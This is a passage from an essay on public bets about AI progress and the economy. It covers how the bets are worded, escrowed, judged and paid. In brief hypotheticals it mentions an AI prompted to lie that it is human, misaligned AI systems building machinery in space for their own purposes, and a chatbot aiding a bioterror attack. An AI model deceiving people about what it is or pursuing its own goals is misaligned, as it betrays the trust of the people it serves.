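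As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that either man had conceded or that a computer had passed the bet's Turing test. A September 2025 copy of the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* shows that 524 people together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

AI has passed easier versions of the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes experiments in which people chatted with a person and a language model at the same time and then had to pick out the person. When the models were given the right prompts, participants took them for human as often as they did actual people. The AI critic Gary Marcus answered in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many people some of the time doesn't mean a model could fool a trained judge for hours. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules require that harder test, but models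 have improved a great deal since Marcus wrote.

The difficulty may now be finding a model that will pretend to be human. A computer will fail if it tells the judge it is a machine or shows that it knows far too much. In *AGI When?*, a discussion among prediction market traders, one commenter argues that nobody will train an AI to lie so thoroughly, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. That seems too strong, since prompts were enough in San Diego. But the bet offers little reward for trying, because a developer would get nothing and Kurzweil would have to pay for an early session to win money that goes to charity.

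The commenter also thought one of the men might concede without a test. Kurzweil has already passed up a chance to claim victory. When some people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he tried the chatbot and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Kapor was confident too, and told Kelly in 2008 that he would happily double or even quadruple the stakes.

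A bet's subject can also go out of fashion over twenty-seven years. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research center CHIA, notes that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

### Promising to donate later

Kaufman has used cheaper arrangements for his own long bets. When he trusts the other person and the sum is small, they confirm the bet by email. For larger sums, they can put money in a joint investment account. He reserves Long Bets for people he trusts very little, because it is expensive. In *Long Term Bets* (2019), he calculates that if investments return 4% on top of 2% inflation, the foundation would get 41% of the money after 30 years.

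Kaufman suggests that a trusted friend could instead invest both stakes and pass everything to the winner's charity, and he offers to be that friend. The foundation would then take no share, but the bettors would probably lose the early tax deduction, because giving money to a friend isn't a charitable donation.

The simplest method is for each side to promise to donate if it loses. In May 2025 Vasco Grilo made this kind of bet with David Manheim, a "superforecaster," meaning someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. If US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organization Manheim chooses. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses. The donation is due in January 2028. They signed the agreement only by putting their names in a forum post, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025).

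The odds imply a one-in-three chance of such high unemployment. Long Bets would have turned the bet down because the odds aren't even. Grilo can also keep his $2,000 invested until he loses. At the 5% real return he expects from his shares, depositing the money without interest would have cost him about $270. But each man has to rely on the other's word, as in Grilo's bet with Colbourn. At least Grilo and Manheim both expect to be around in 2028, and the sums are small.

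Both men rely on official figures to settle the bet. If the government stopped collecting them, or changed them for political reasons, Manheim would want to appoint an arbiter or call off the bet. Grilo said he would be happy to do that if they agreed the change was significant.

Manheim expected AI to take some jobs, but he was also pessimistic about US economic policy. He thought the odds were close to fair and mostly wanted his views on record. Some readers objected that other people learn very little from bets like this. One of them, Dan Keys, would rather see people hold out for odds they consider very profitable. Another, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that Grilo was willing to offer the same 2 to 1 on unemployment in 2029, which gives AI two more years to replace workers. Kwa thought Manheim should therefore have asked for at least 3 to 1 on 2027.

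They have a point, as did the readers who made a similar complaint about Colbourn's 2024 bet. Manheim also called the bet a hedge, since money would be worth more to him if he was right. But he won't receive any money, so the hedge works only if an organization he cares about needs donations more when unemployment is high.

### How much a charity bettor has at stake

People who already give to charity may not lose much by losing a charity bet. If Ana gives $2,000 a year and loses $1,000 to Ben's charity, she can cut her other donations by $1,000, so that her usual causes lose the money instead of her. For someone like her, the bet is a weak version of Tabarrok's tax on bullshit. It is a stronger tax on Grilo, who bets to raise money for animals and would see a loss as money taken from them.

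How much a loss matters also depends on what Ana thinks of Ben's charity. Suppose they each put $1,000 into a ten-year Long Bet, and Kaufman's assumptions hold. The winning charity gets $2,967. If Ana had invested her $1,000 herself, her charity would have received $1,967. The table shows the chance of winning she needs for the bet to be worthwhile. In the second column, Ben would otherwise have spent his $1,000 on himself. In the third, he would have invested it for ten years and then given it to his charity.

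| Value to Ana of $1 for Ben's charity | Ben wouldn't have donated | Ben would have donated anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| 25 cents | 55% | 77% |
| 50 cents | 33% | 99% |
| $1 | Any chance | Never worthwhile |

If Ana likes Ben's charity as much as her own and he wouldn't otherwise have donated, she should accept even a bet she is sure to lose, because it makes him donate $1,000. If he would have donated anyway, the bet's only effect is to give part of their money to the foundation. So an outsider can't tell how likely Ana thinks the event is without knowing what she thinks of both charities. Bettors can limit this problem by each choosing a charity that the other considers useless.

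However, sending the winnings to charity removes some of the reasons people give for not betting. Hanson noted that offers to bet can look greedy, but a bettor who can't keep the money is hard to accuse of greed. Sumner dreads having to get people to pay up, which is less awkward when the money is for someone else.

The charity also has a reason to want payment. But it can only remind the loser if it knows about the bet, and Grilo and Manheim don't have to choose their organizations until the donation is due. They could have named the charities at the start and sent each one the terms. Even then, a charity might hesitate to embarrass a donor publicly over $1,000. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who have also promised donations on a bet about AI, have more people watching them.

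### Paying the pessimist's charity first

Long Bets is as useless as escrow to someone betting on human extinction, because if they won, no charity would be left to receive the winnings.

The pessimist's charity benefits only if the optimist pays it first, as Grilo did with €10,000 for PauseAI and bruce did with $5,000 for PauseAI US. In the comments on *Legal template for conditional gift deed*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thanked bruce and welcomed others who wanted to name the group as the beneficiary of a bet.

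However, paying first brings back the risk of default. PauseAI US has little reason to press for repayment, because it already has its $5,000 and gains nothing directly if Colbourn repays bruce. Only an organization that bruce might choose to receive the repayment would have a reason to remind Colbourn. The tax deduction is also less certain, because a donor who has arranged to get money back from someone else may not be able to deduct the whole gift.

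## Wording the bet and choosing a judge

Even if a charity or an escrow agent holds the money, somebody has to decide who won, and honest bettors can disagree. In December 2025 *Time* made the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. According to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*, Polymarket and Kalshi both ruled against people who had bet on "AI," because the people who build AI are not AI. On Polymarket alone, bettors had put more than $6 million on "AI."

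Everybody could see what the magazine had printed, but they disagreed about whether the wording of the bet covered it. The exchanges could end the dispute because they controlled the money. Two people who bet through a forum post have no exchange to do this, so they have to agree on the answer or choose a judge in advance.

Bets on AI are prone to such arguments because the underlying disagreement is usually vague. Bettors who disagree about whether AI will transform the economy can't look up the answer. They could bet on the unemployment rate instead, but it might stay low in a transformed economy or shoot up in an ordinary depression. A proxy bet, like Lermen's bets on policy, is a bet on a measurable event that stands in for the real question. Bettors usually have to choose between a proxy that is easy to check and one that is close to what they disagree about.

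### DeBoer's 17 conditions

The writer Freddie deBoer wanted figures that were easy to check because he thought terms like "AGI" let people keep changing the criteria. In February 2026 he offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be basically normal on February 14, 2029. He defined "normal" with 17 conditions, reproduced in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, and would lose if any one of them failed. The table summarizes the conditions and shows the chance that traders using play money gave each one in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. Changes are measured from February 2026.

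| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |
| Productivity grows by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers fall by at most 45% in total | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Real GDP changes by between −30% and +35% | 86% |
| College graduates earn at least 30% more than high school graduates | 87% |
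| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Jobs in professional and business services fall by at most 35% | 87% |
| The S&P 500 changes by between −60% and +225% | 87% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labor force | 87% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| Inflation averages between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
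| Median household income falls by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| Median real pay in computer and mathematical jobs falls by at most 60% | 92% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |

Many readers thought the limits were absurdly wide. In a comment on the economist Arnold Kling's post *AI and the Economy*, deBoer replied that he had found it hard to set limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break. Unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier, for reasons other than AI.

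The condition about occupational categories is much harder to meet than it looks. Kling warned that deBoer could lose the bet if some tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into about two dozen major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. One Manifold user assumed he meant the major groups. Another thought the bureau used "category" for the detailed occupations, and pointed out that AI already threatens interpreters and translators.

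If each category independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance that at least one does is about 2% with 23 major groups and 55% with 800 occupations. DeBoer could have fixed this by counting only categories that start with at least a million jobs.

Having so many conditions also makes the bet riskier for him than any one of them would alone. If 17 independent conditions are each 97% likely to hold, there is only a 60% chance that all of them do. Manifold's traders put the chance that all 17 would hold at 61%, close to the 71% they gave the least likely one. Kling's own estimate was about 60%, leaving aside the problem of small categories. Multiplying the 17 Manifold prices gives just 8%, but the conditions are far from independent, because a collapse in employment would probably break several limits at once. The individual prices probably also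 exaggerate the danger, because few traders will tie up money for three years to correct them.

The bet would be better designed if deBoer lost only when at least two conditions failed, so that a single fluke couldn't decide it. In the 97% example, this would raise his chance of winning from 60% to 91%. Alternatively, the bettors could put about $294 on each condition, so that a bad few years for translators would cost him $294 instead of $5,000.

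Some of the other conditions need more work. The US Gini coefficient is around 0.5 for income but above 0.8 for wealth. DeBoer presumably meant income, because he would already have lost if he had meant wealth. The Census Bureau publishes each year's household incomes the following September, so the 2028 figures won't be available by February 14, 2029. The bettors would have to wait or agree to use the 2027 figures.

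Grilo and Manheim have much less to argue about, because their bet depends on a single figure, the average of the monthly US unemployment rates in 2027. A brief shock also distorts a yearly average less than it distorts a single month's rate. In 2020 the monthly rate peaked at nearly 15%, but the average for the year was about 8%.

### Alexander's answer

In a reply quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, Alexander put his median date for AGI in the early 2030s and said it might take a few more years to affect the economy this much. But he was willing to make the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarizes an interview in which deBoer complained that AI enthusiasts make extravagant predictions and then retreat to longer periods when pressed. The two had not agreed on a bet by then.

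DeBoer's complaint is fair against executives who predict mass unemployment within a couple of years, but not against someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s. Alexander later gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs would exist by 2027, and a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within three years of becoming able to. Multiplying the two gives about 6%, so he would have been foolish to accept even odds for 2029 unless he expected deBoer's limits to be breached for some other reason.

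Alexander and deBoer could have changed the odds instead of the date. If Alexander thought there was a 20% chance that at least one condition would fail by 2029, he could have staked up to $1,250 against deBoer's $5,000. The bet would then have been settled seven years sooner. Kling would bet differently on the two dates, because he expects many or all of the limits to fail within six or eight years. If he is right, deBoer could win in 2029 and still be wrong about AI.

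### Ten tasks and a panel

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced a bet between Marcus and Brundage on December 30, 2024. They bet directly on what AI can do, so they needed people to judge the outcome. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even, though Marcus warned readers not to infer his own beliefs from the odds.

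They grouped the tasks by the kind of person who can do them:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
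- The most capable people: write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

To complete eight of the ten tasks, AI must produce at least one of the prize-worthy books, screenplays or discoveries, or two if it fails one of the other seven tasks. A reader thought these terms favored Marcus, because such achievements verge on superintelligence and few people could match them. The bet may therefore depend on three judgments of quality, of a kind on which prize juries often disagree.

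The judges also have to consider tasks that nobody has tried with AI, because the terms say AI passes a task if it could have done it by the deadline with no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This is fair to Brundage, since no company has much reason to build a system that writes obituaries. But it is harder to judge what AI could have done than what it did. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide.

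Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement, and the terms don't cover what happens if they can't agree. In Kurzweil and Kapor's older bet, a foundation can fill an empty judge's seat. Marcus and Brundage have less reason than most bettors to block a decision, though, because each has promised to donate his own stake whatever happens. Stalling would only let the loser keep control over where his money goes.

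The bettors have already tightened some of the wording. The biographies and obituaries must now match those in the *New York Times*, which is surely beyond most ordinary adults. The proof task originally covered arbitrary proofs from the literature, but the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. It now covers 20 papers from different fields, and AI has to get all of them right. Their proofs must rest on results already in computer-checked libraries, or be reachable from those results with a limited amount of extra reading. The bettors haven't yet set that limit.

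A year before the deadline, whether AI has completed several of the tasks probably depends more on their wording than on further progress. AI now writes most of the code at many software companies, but even good human programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug. AI is also now good enough at mathematics that the proof task looks achievable. If it proves a famous conjecture, the judges will have to decide whether that counts as a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, even though mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

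### Letting the opponent decide

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a bet with Caplan in which Caplan decides who has won. Karnofsky thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically but isn't sure whether for better or worse. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These stakes imply a 16.7% chance that Karnofsky wins.

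The economy would have to grow 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would be only 1.8 times as large. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet in every previous 20-year period.

The bettors needed a judge because official figures might leave out the changes Karnofsky expects. If misaligned AI systems built vast amounts of machinery in space for their own purposes, statisticians might not count it, because no country would own it and no person would buy it. Caplan has promised to include such production.

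Karnofsky has some protection even though Caplan judges the bet. He wins if Caplan finds it plausible, even if not probable, that the economy crossed one of the limits in a single year. The limits are also so extreme that a close result is unlikely, and Caplan must care more about protecting his long public record of bets than about $5,000. The greater danger is an honest mistake. Someone who has argued for 20 years that AI growth will be ordinary may find reports of an enormous machine economy implausible when other people don't.

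If Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated, Alex Tabarrok takes over as judge, followed by Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma. A successor would only name a winner, because the death or incapacity of either bettor cancels the payment.

That clause favors Caplan. A disaster that halves the world economy could easily kill one of them, and Karnofsky would then win without being paid. Suppose Karnofsky puts the chance of quadrupling at 10% and of halving at 10%. His expected gain is $200, but if half of the disasters would kill or incapacitate one of the two men, he should expect to lose $50.

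### An AI crash measured by revenue

Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch relied on company accounts for the $5,000 against $25,000 bet whose odds came up at the start. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, they define a crash as at least two of these three events:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
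- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the last one of 2026.

A reader noticed that the bet's wording didn't describe the crash Ellen was predicting. Ellen thought AI companies were spending too much on data centers and investors would probably pull out by 2029. In the meantime, Ellen thought it most plausible that customers would mostly keep paying for their subscriptions. Ellen could therefore have been right about the crash and still lost the bet.

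Ellen had wanted to measure investment, but each measure they discussed had a flaw. One large deal for a company like SpaceX could raise total venture capital sharply. Anthropic's valuation might stay high in a slump, because its executives would avoid selling shares at a lower price. They could have counted the AI start-ups that the investor Y Combinator funded, but Ellen thought Y Combinator would be the last to lose its enthusiasm for AI. Abramovitch wanted to avoid anything that interest rates or tariffs could move, so they settled on revenue.

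A bet on share prices would have been closer to Ellen's view. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026* counts a sustained fall of at least 20% in seven large technology stocks, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 index that major financial media explicitly blame on an AI bubble. The first test doesn't specify whether all seven stocks have to fall or only their combined value. The second is meant to exclude crashes with other causes, but it leaves journalists to judge the cause.

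When the bet began in May 2025, Ellen thought he had about a 25% chance of winning, so he expected to gain $2,500 on average. Within two weeks he had lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he said he would honor the bet. Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at about 4%, mostly from the possibility that one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil.

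Abramovitch has won by a wide margin. OpenAI reportedly had $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025, and by early 2026 both it and Anthropic had passed their thresholds for both years. Revenue accumulates over the year, so nothing later could bring them back below the thresholds. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a figure about 40 times the bet's threshold for Anthropic, and NVIDIA announced data center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, nearly 13 times its threshold.

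Abramovitch has said he asked Ellen for payment months before the bet was due to end. The published terms don't cover early settlement, so Ellen could reasonably have waited until January. Neither man seems to have announced a payment. The bet never tested Ellen's forecast of an investment crash by 2029, so that forecast is still open.

The bet's terms also contain an ambiguity that turned out not to matter. Nvidia's financial year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar year, so "Q4 2026" could mean either the quarter that ended in January 2026 or the one that ends around the end of 2026. If sales at Nvidia and one other company had collapsed in the summer of 2026, $30,000 could have depended on which quarter the bettors meant.

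### Pinker, Rees and the origin of COVID-19

Rees and Pinker's $400 bet on Long Bets shows the problem with making a bet depend on a disaster's cause, which may be impossible to prove even when the disaster is obvious. Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident with the same effect as an attack, would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Pinker bet against him.

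COVID-19 killed well over a million people in 2020, so the size of the disaster was no longer in doubt. Rees should win if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker should win if it spread to people from animals, as many scientists believe. The origin is still disputed, and the bet remained open past its deadline. The Long Now Foundation can decide it, but its staff have no special knowledge of where the virus came from.

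Rees and Pinker needed a standard of proof and a date for applying it. Named experts could have decided which origin of COVID-19 was more likely on the evidence available at the end of 2022. In 2024 two judges settled a $100,000 bet on the same question after the bettors, the entrepreneur Saar Wilf and Peter Miller, had debated it at length. Both judges favored a natural origin.

A panel could also divide the money. If it thought there was a 30% chance that a laboratory accident had happened, Rees's charity would get 30% and Pinker's the rest. Both sides might find this easier to accept than a verdict, and they would have less reason to argue about the burden of proof.

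A bet on whether AI will cause a million deaths could lead to the same dispute. If terrorists released an engineered virus after asking a chatbot for help, the bettors could argue for years about whether AI had caused the deaths or the terrorists would have succeeded without it. The simplest solution is to leave the cause out of the bet, as Caplan was willing to do in 2017, and adjust the odds.

### Alexander's early victory

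In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 on whether AI image generators would learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly. They agreed on five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key. A model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one try for at least three of the five prompts.

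After only three months, Alexander announced that he had won. A reader with access to Imagen, a Google model that was not yet public, had run the prompts, and Alexander thought three of the results passed. But Imagen didn't draw people at the time, so the prompts had asked for robots instead. Vitor and many other readers also thought some details were wrong, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

Alexander won in 2025, shortly before the deadline, when an OpenAI model handled all five prompts. His prediction was right, but he had claimed success too early. He thought the test was about arranging objects, so replacing people with robots seemed harmless to him, but Vitor hadn't agreed to the change. Even with a detailed list of prompts, they disagreed about pictures they could both see, so they still needed a judge. They could have asked several people who didn't know about the bet to check each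 detail and decide by majority vote.

### Terms for a bet to 2030

Suppose Ana thinks AI will soon put many people out of work, and she stakes $1,000 against Ben's $4,000. They could write the bet like this:

1. Ana wins if the US unemployment rate averages at least 10% in any calendar year from 2027 through 2030, whatever the cause. Otherwise Ben wins.
2. The rate is the seasonally adjusted monthly figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If one or two months are missing, the average covers the others. If more are missing, or if a change of method moves the rate by over half a percentage point, the arbiter chooses the closest substitute.
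3. Ana and Ben use the figures on the bureau's website on March 1 of the following year and ignore later revisions.
4. The stakes are in December 2026 dollars. The loser adds the rise in US consumer prices up to the latest month available on the day of payment.
5. The bet ends as soon as a year qualifies under these terms. Either bettor can concede earlier in writing, but neither can claim victory on other evidence. The loser pays within 60 days.
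6. Carla settles any dispute. If she is unavailable, David does, and after him Erin. All three have agreed to serve. The arbiter picks the side that is more likely to be right on the evidence available, answers within 60 days and cannot cancel the bet.
7. If all three are unavailable, Ana and Ben each name one person, and those two choose an arbiter. A bettor who names nobody within 30 days loses.
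8. If Ana or Ben dies before the bet is decided, it is off. If the loser dies after that, the estate owes the money.

The allowance for missing months is reasonable, since the bureau never published an unemployment rate for October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped its household survey. Grilo and Manheim's formula adds up 12 monthly rates and divides by 12, so another shutdown like that in 2027 would leave them without an answer.

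A fixed date for revisions works for unemployment because the bureau usually revises it only slightly. Estimates of economic output change more, so the growth bettors agreed to wait for the government's third estimate if the result was close. Inflation matters even over four years. If prices rise by 3% a year, Ben's $4,000 becomes $4,502.

When several people take one side of a bet, each should be able to concede separately. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu challenged people who expected AGI soon. Barnett conceded in March 2023, but Besiroglu did not concede until December.

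The arbiter can't cancel the bet, because a losing bettor would then have a reason to create confusion in the hope of a cancellation. For the same reason, a bettor who refuses to help choose a new arbiter loses the bet.

The clause about death would be a mistake in a prepaid bet. If Ben had already paid Ana and she died in 2028, her estate would keep his money. He should ask for at least his prepayment back, adjusted for inflation, even if the bet is still undecided. Apart from that, a prepaid bet on extinction can use a much simpler test, like the one in Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn.

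Before they sign, Ana and Ben should each write down who would win in a few awkward cases, then compare answers. The cases might include a financial crisis unrelated to AI, or a government that hires everyone AI replaces. Ana should worry most about people who lose their jobs and stop looking for work, because the bureau doesn't count them as unemployed. AI could put millions of people out of work without pushing the unemployment rate to 10%. She might do better to bet on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job.

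## What happened when public bets came due

Good wording can settle who has lost, but in most of these bets the loser then has little reason to pay except conscience and reputation. Enough public bets have now ended, some with the loser conceding early, to judge how well those motives work.

### Metals and a case of wine

The best-known bet between a pessimist and an optimist was about metal prices. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who expected raw materials to keep getting cheaper, offered to bet against anyone who thought they would become scarce. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues. They chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same amounts cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would.

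Neither side deposited any money or knew how large the debt would be. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, but Simon's possible loss was unlimited, and he would have owed $2,000 if prices had tripled. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a list of prices and a check for $576.07, with no letter.

Ehrlich still expected scarcity, so this is a rare example of a pessimist paying without having changed his mind. The two men never agreed on a larger bet. Simon suggested one for up to $20,000, and Ehrlich didn't take it. *Truth Serum*, a post on Caplan's blog, recounts that in 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets, and Simon refused them all. Critics thought he lacked the courage of his convictions. Simon answered that he had made predictions about human well-being, and the new bets weren't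 really about that.

In a bar in Bremen in 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of fine wine that somebody would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Both had half forgotten the bet when Per Snaprud, a Swedish journalist who had interviewed Chalmers about it at the time, reminded them two decades later.

By June 2023 researchers had tested two leading theories of consciousness against each other, and the results did not fully support either. At a conference in New York, Koch conceded and gave Chalmers the wine on stage. The terms were loose enough for Koch to have argued that one of the candidate signatures of consciousness counted, but he would have had to argue it in front of most of the experts in his field. He offered to repeat the bet for another 25 years, by the end of which he would be 91.

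A winner can also forget when a bet ends. Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* describes a 2011 bet on education statistics that Caplan mistakenly thought had another year to run. The loser noticed that Caplan hadn't been in touch, checked the figures and announced the loss himself.

Caplan bet the commentator Mark Steyn $100 at even odds that no large member of the European Union would leave before January 1, 2020. Britain left on January 31 of that year, so Caplan won by a month. Steyn paid, though perhaps not quickly. In a comment under Caplan's *Steyn on Our EU Bet* (2020), the economist David Henderson wrote that his own payment to Caplan seemed to have come well before Steyn's.

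### Two forecasters concede early

The clearest test of reputation in a bet on AI began in April 2022. A forum post had put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, thought this was far too high and offered to bet up to $1,000. They listed seven milestones:

- AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams.
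- It scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- It solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, on its first attempt.
- It wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed.
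- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if AI had reached no more than one of the milestones by the deadline. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2030, so he needed to be at least 75% sure that AI would reach at least two of the milestones by then.

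One reader complained that anyone taking the 2030 bet would lock up money for eight years to earn 33%, less than an index fund would probably return. That would be a good objection if the bet had required escrow, but Helm-Burger had only promised to pay, so he could keep his $1,500 invested.

Barnett's confidence fell within months, after a Google model did much better on MATH than he had expected. He downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He then put his chance of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. On March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he conceded both bets.

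Barnett hadn't yet lost under the terms of the bet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% on all 57 subjects. He thought any win would probably be on a technicality, so he preferred to settle the bet. He didn't ask Besiroglu to do the same, and Besiroglu waited until December.

One of the winners accepted the early settlement but wanted to be able to reverse it if AI progress unexpectedly stalled. That winner later confirmed that both men had paid. By 2025 AI had reached the milestones for test scores and mathematics, though not for dishes and driving, so the two men were right to concede.

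Conceding early cost them money. At 5% interest, waiting from March 2023 until 2030 to pay the $500 on the later bet would have been worth about $140. Barnett had also worried that people would use the bet to say he had been deeply wrong. A reader told him it wouldn't hurt his credibility much, because making the bet was virtuous and few people had been willing to take it. In a community that thinks this way, losing gracefully can improve someone's reputation, which gives a loser another reason to pay.

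The offer nearly caused a dispute over who had accepted it. A third reader replied that they would take the bet, and later believed they had won. Barnett said that he and Besiroglu had never finalized it with them. The reader agreed that this had been unclear and said the forecasting mattered more to them than the money. A less easygoing reader could have accused Barnett and Besiroglu of defaulting, since the offer was public. Bettors who make a public offer should state whether a reply is enough to accept it.

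Another reader wanted the 2030 bet to be void if major AI companies deliberately slowed down. OpenAI then disclosed that it had finished training GPT-4 the previous August and had spent months evaluating it. When somebody asked whether this counted as a slowdown, the reader wasn't sure. If the bet had included that condition, the losers could have used it as an excuse not to pay.

### Caplan's exams

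Barnett was on the other side of a bet with Caplan, who thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria. ChatGPT had just received a D on Caplan's labor economics midterm. Their terms, which Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, published, run until January 30, 2029:

- Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It has one attempt at each.
- Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. If the AI gets an A or A− on at least five exams, he owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes him $500.
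- Barnett pays his $500 in January 2023.
- Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist they agree on, who can replace an unfair exam with an older one. If this happens to more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.
- If the death or incapacity of either man prevents him from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

Since Barnett has already paid, he depends on Caplan's reputation. The terms also don't specify exactly what he gets if he wins, though one more sentence would have made this clear. Presumably Caplan has to return the $500 and add $500 of his own, because otherwise Barnett would only get his money back. Neither man appears to have disputed this.

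In March 2023 a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4, and Caplan graded it. It scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan hadn't expected an A so soon, and he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that relying on past technologies had misled him. Weeks later GPT-4 took an exam for a new course, which had no earlier versions it could have learned from. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark, and Caplan called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

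Caplan still didn't concede. He thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, which is reasonable for a test of six exams. An AI with an independent 90% chance of an A on each exam would get fewer than five A's about 11% of the time. Barnett was also cautious in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He had graded GPT-4 himself and given it an A, but not by a wide enough margin to be sure that it could win the bet.

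By April, The Guardian had covered the bet in *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). Caplan expected to lose but hoped to get lucky. He doesn't seem to have formally conceded or paid since then, although AI has improved enormously. He has until January 2029, and waiting helps him. The two had allowed for expected inflation when they set the terms, but Caplan noted that high inflation was reducing the real value of what he might owe. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1,000 paid in January 2029 will buy what $837 bought when the bet began.

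Caplan has at least graded fairly enough to hurt his own side of the bet. Readers have called his marking capricious and accused him of deducting points for political disagreement. GPT-4's lowest mark on the second exam, 10 out of 15, was for an answer about a universal basic income, which Caplan opposes. He still gave GPT-4 an A on the exam and published its answers so that others could check his marking. A bettor can't count on every judge with money at stake to grade this fairly, but Barnett also has the right to appeal.

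### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI could earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high school students. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest in any year from 2022 to 2025 could do so under that contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They staked no money, only "1 bit of epistemic credit," as Christiano explains in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

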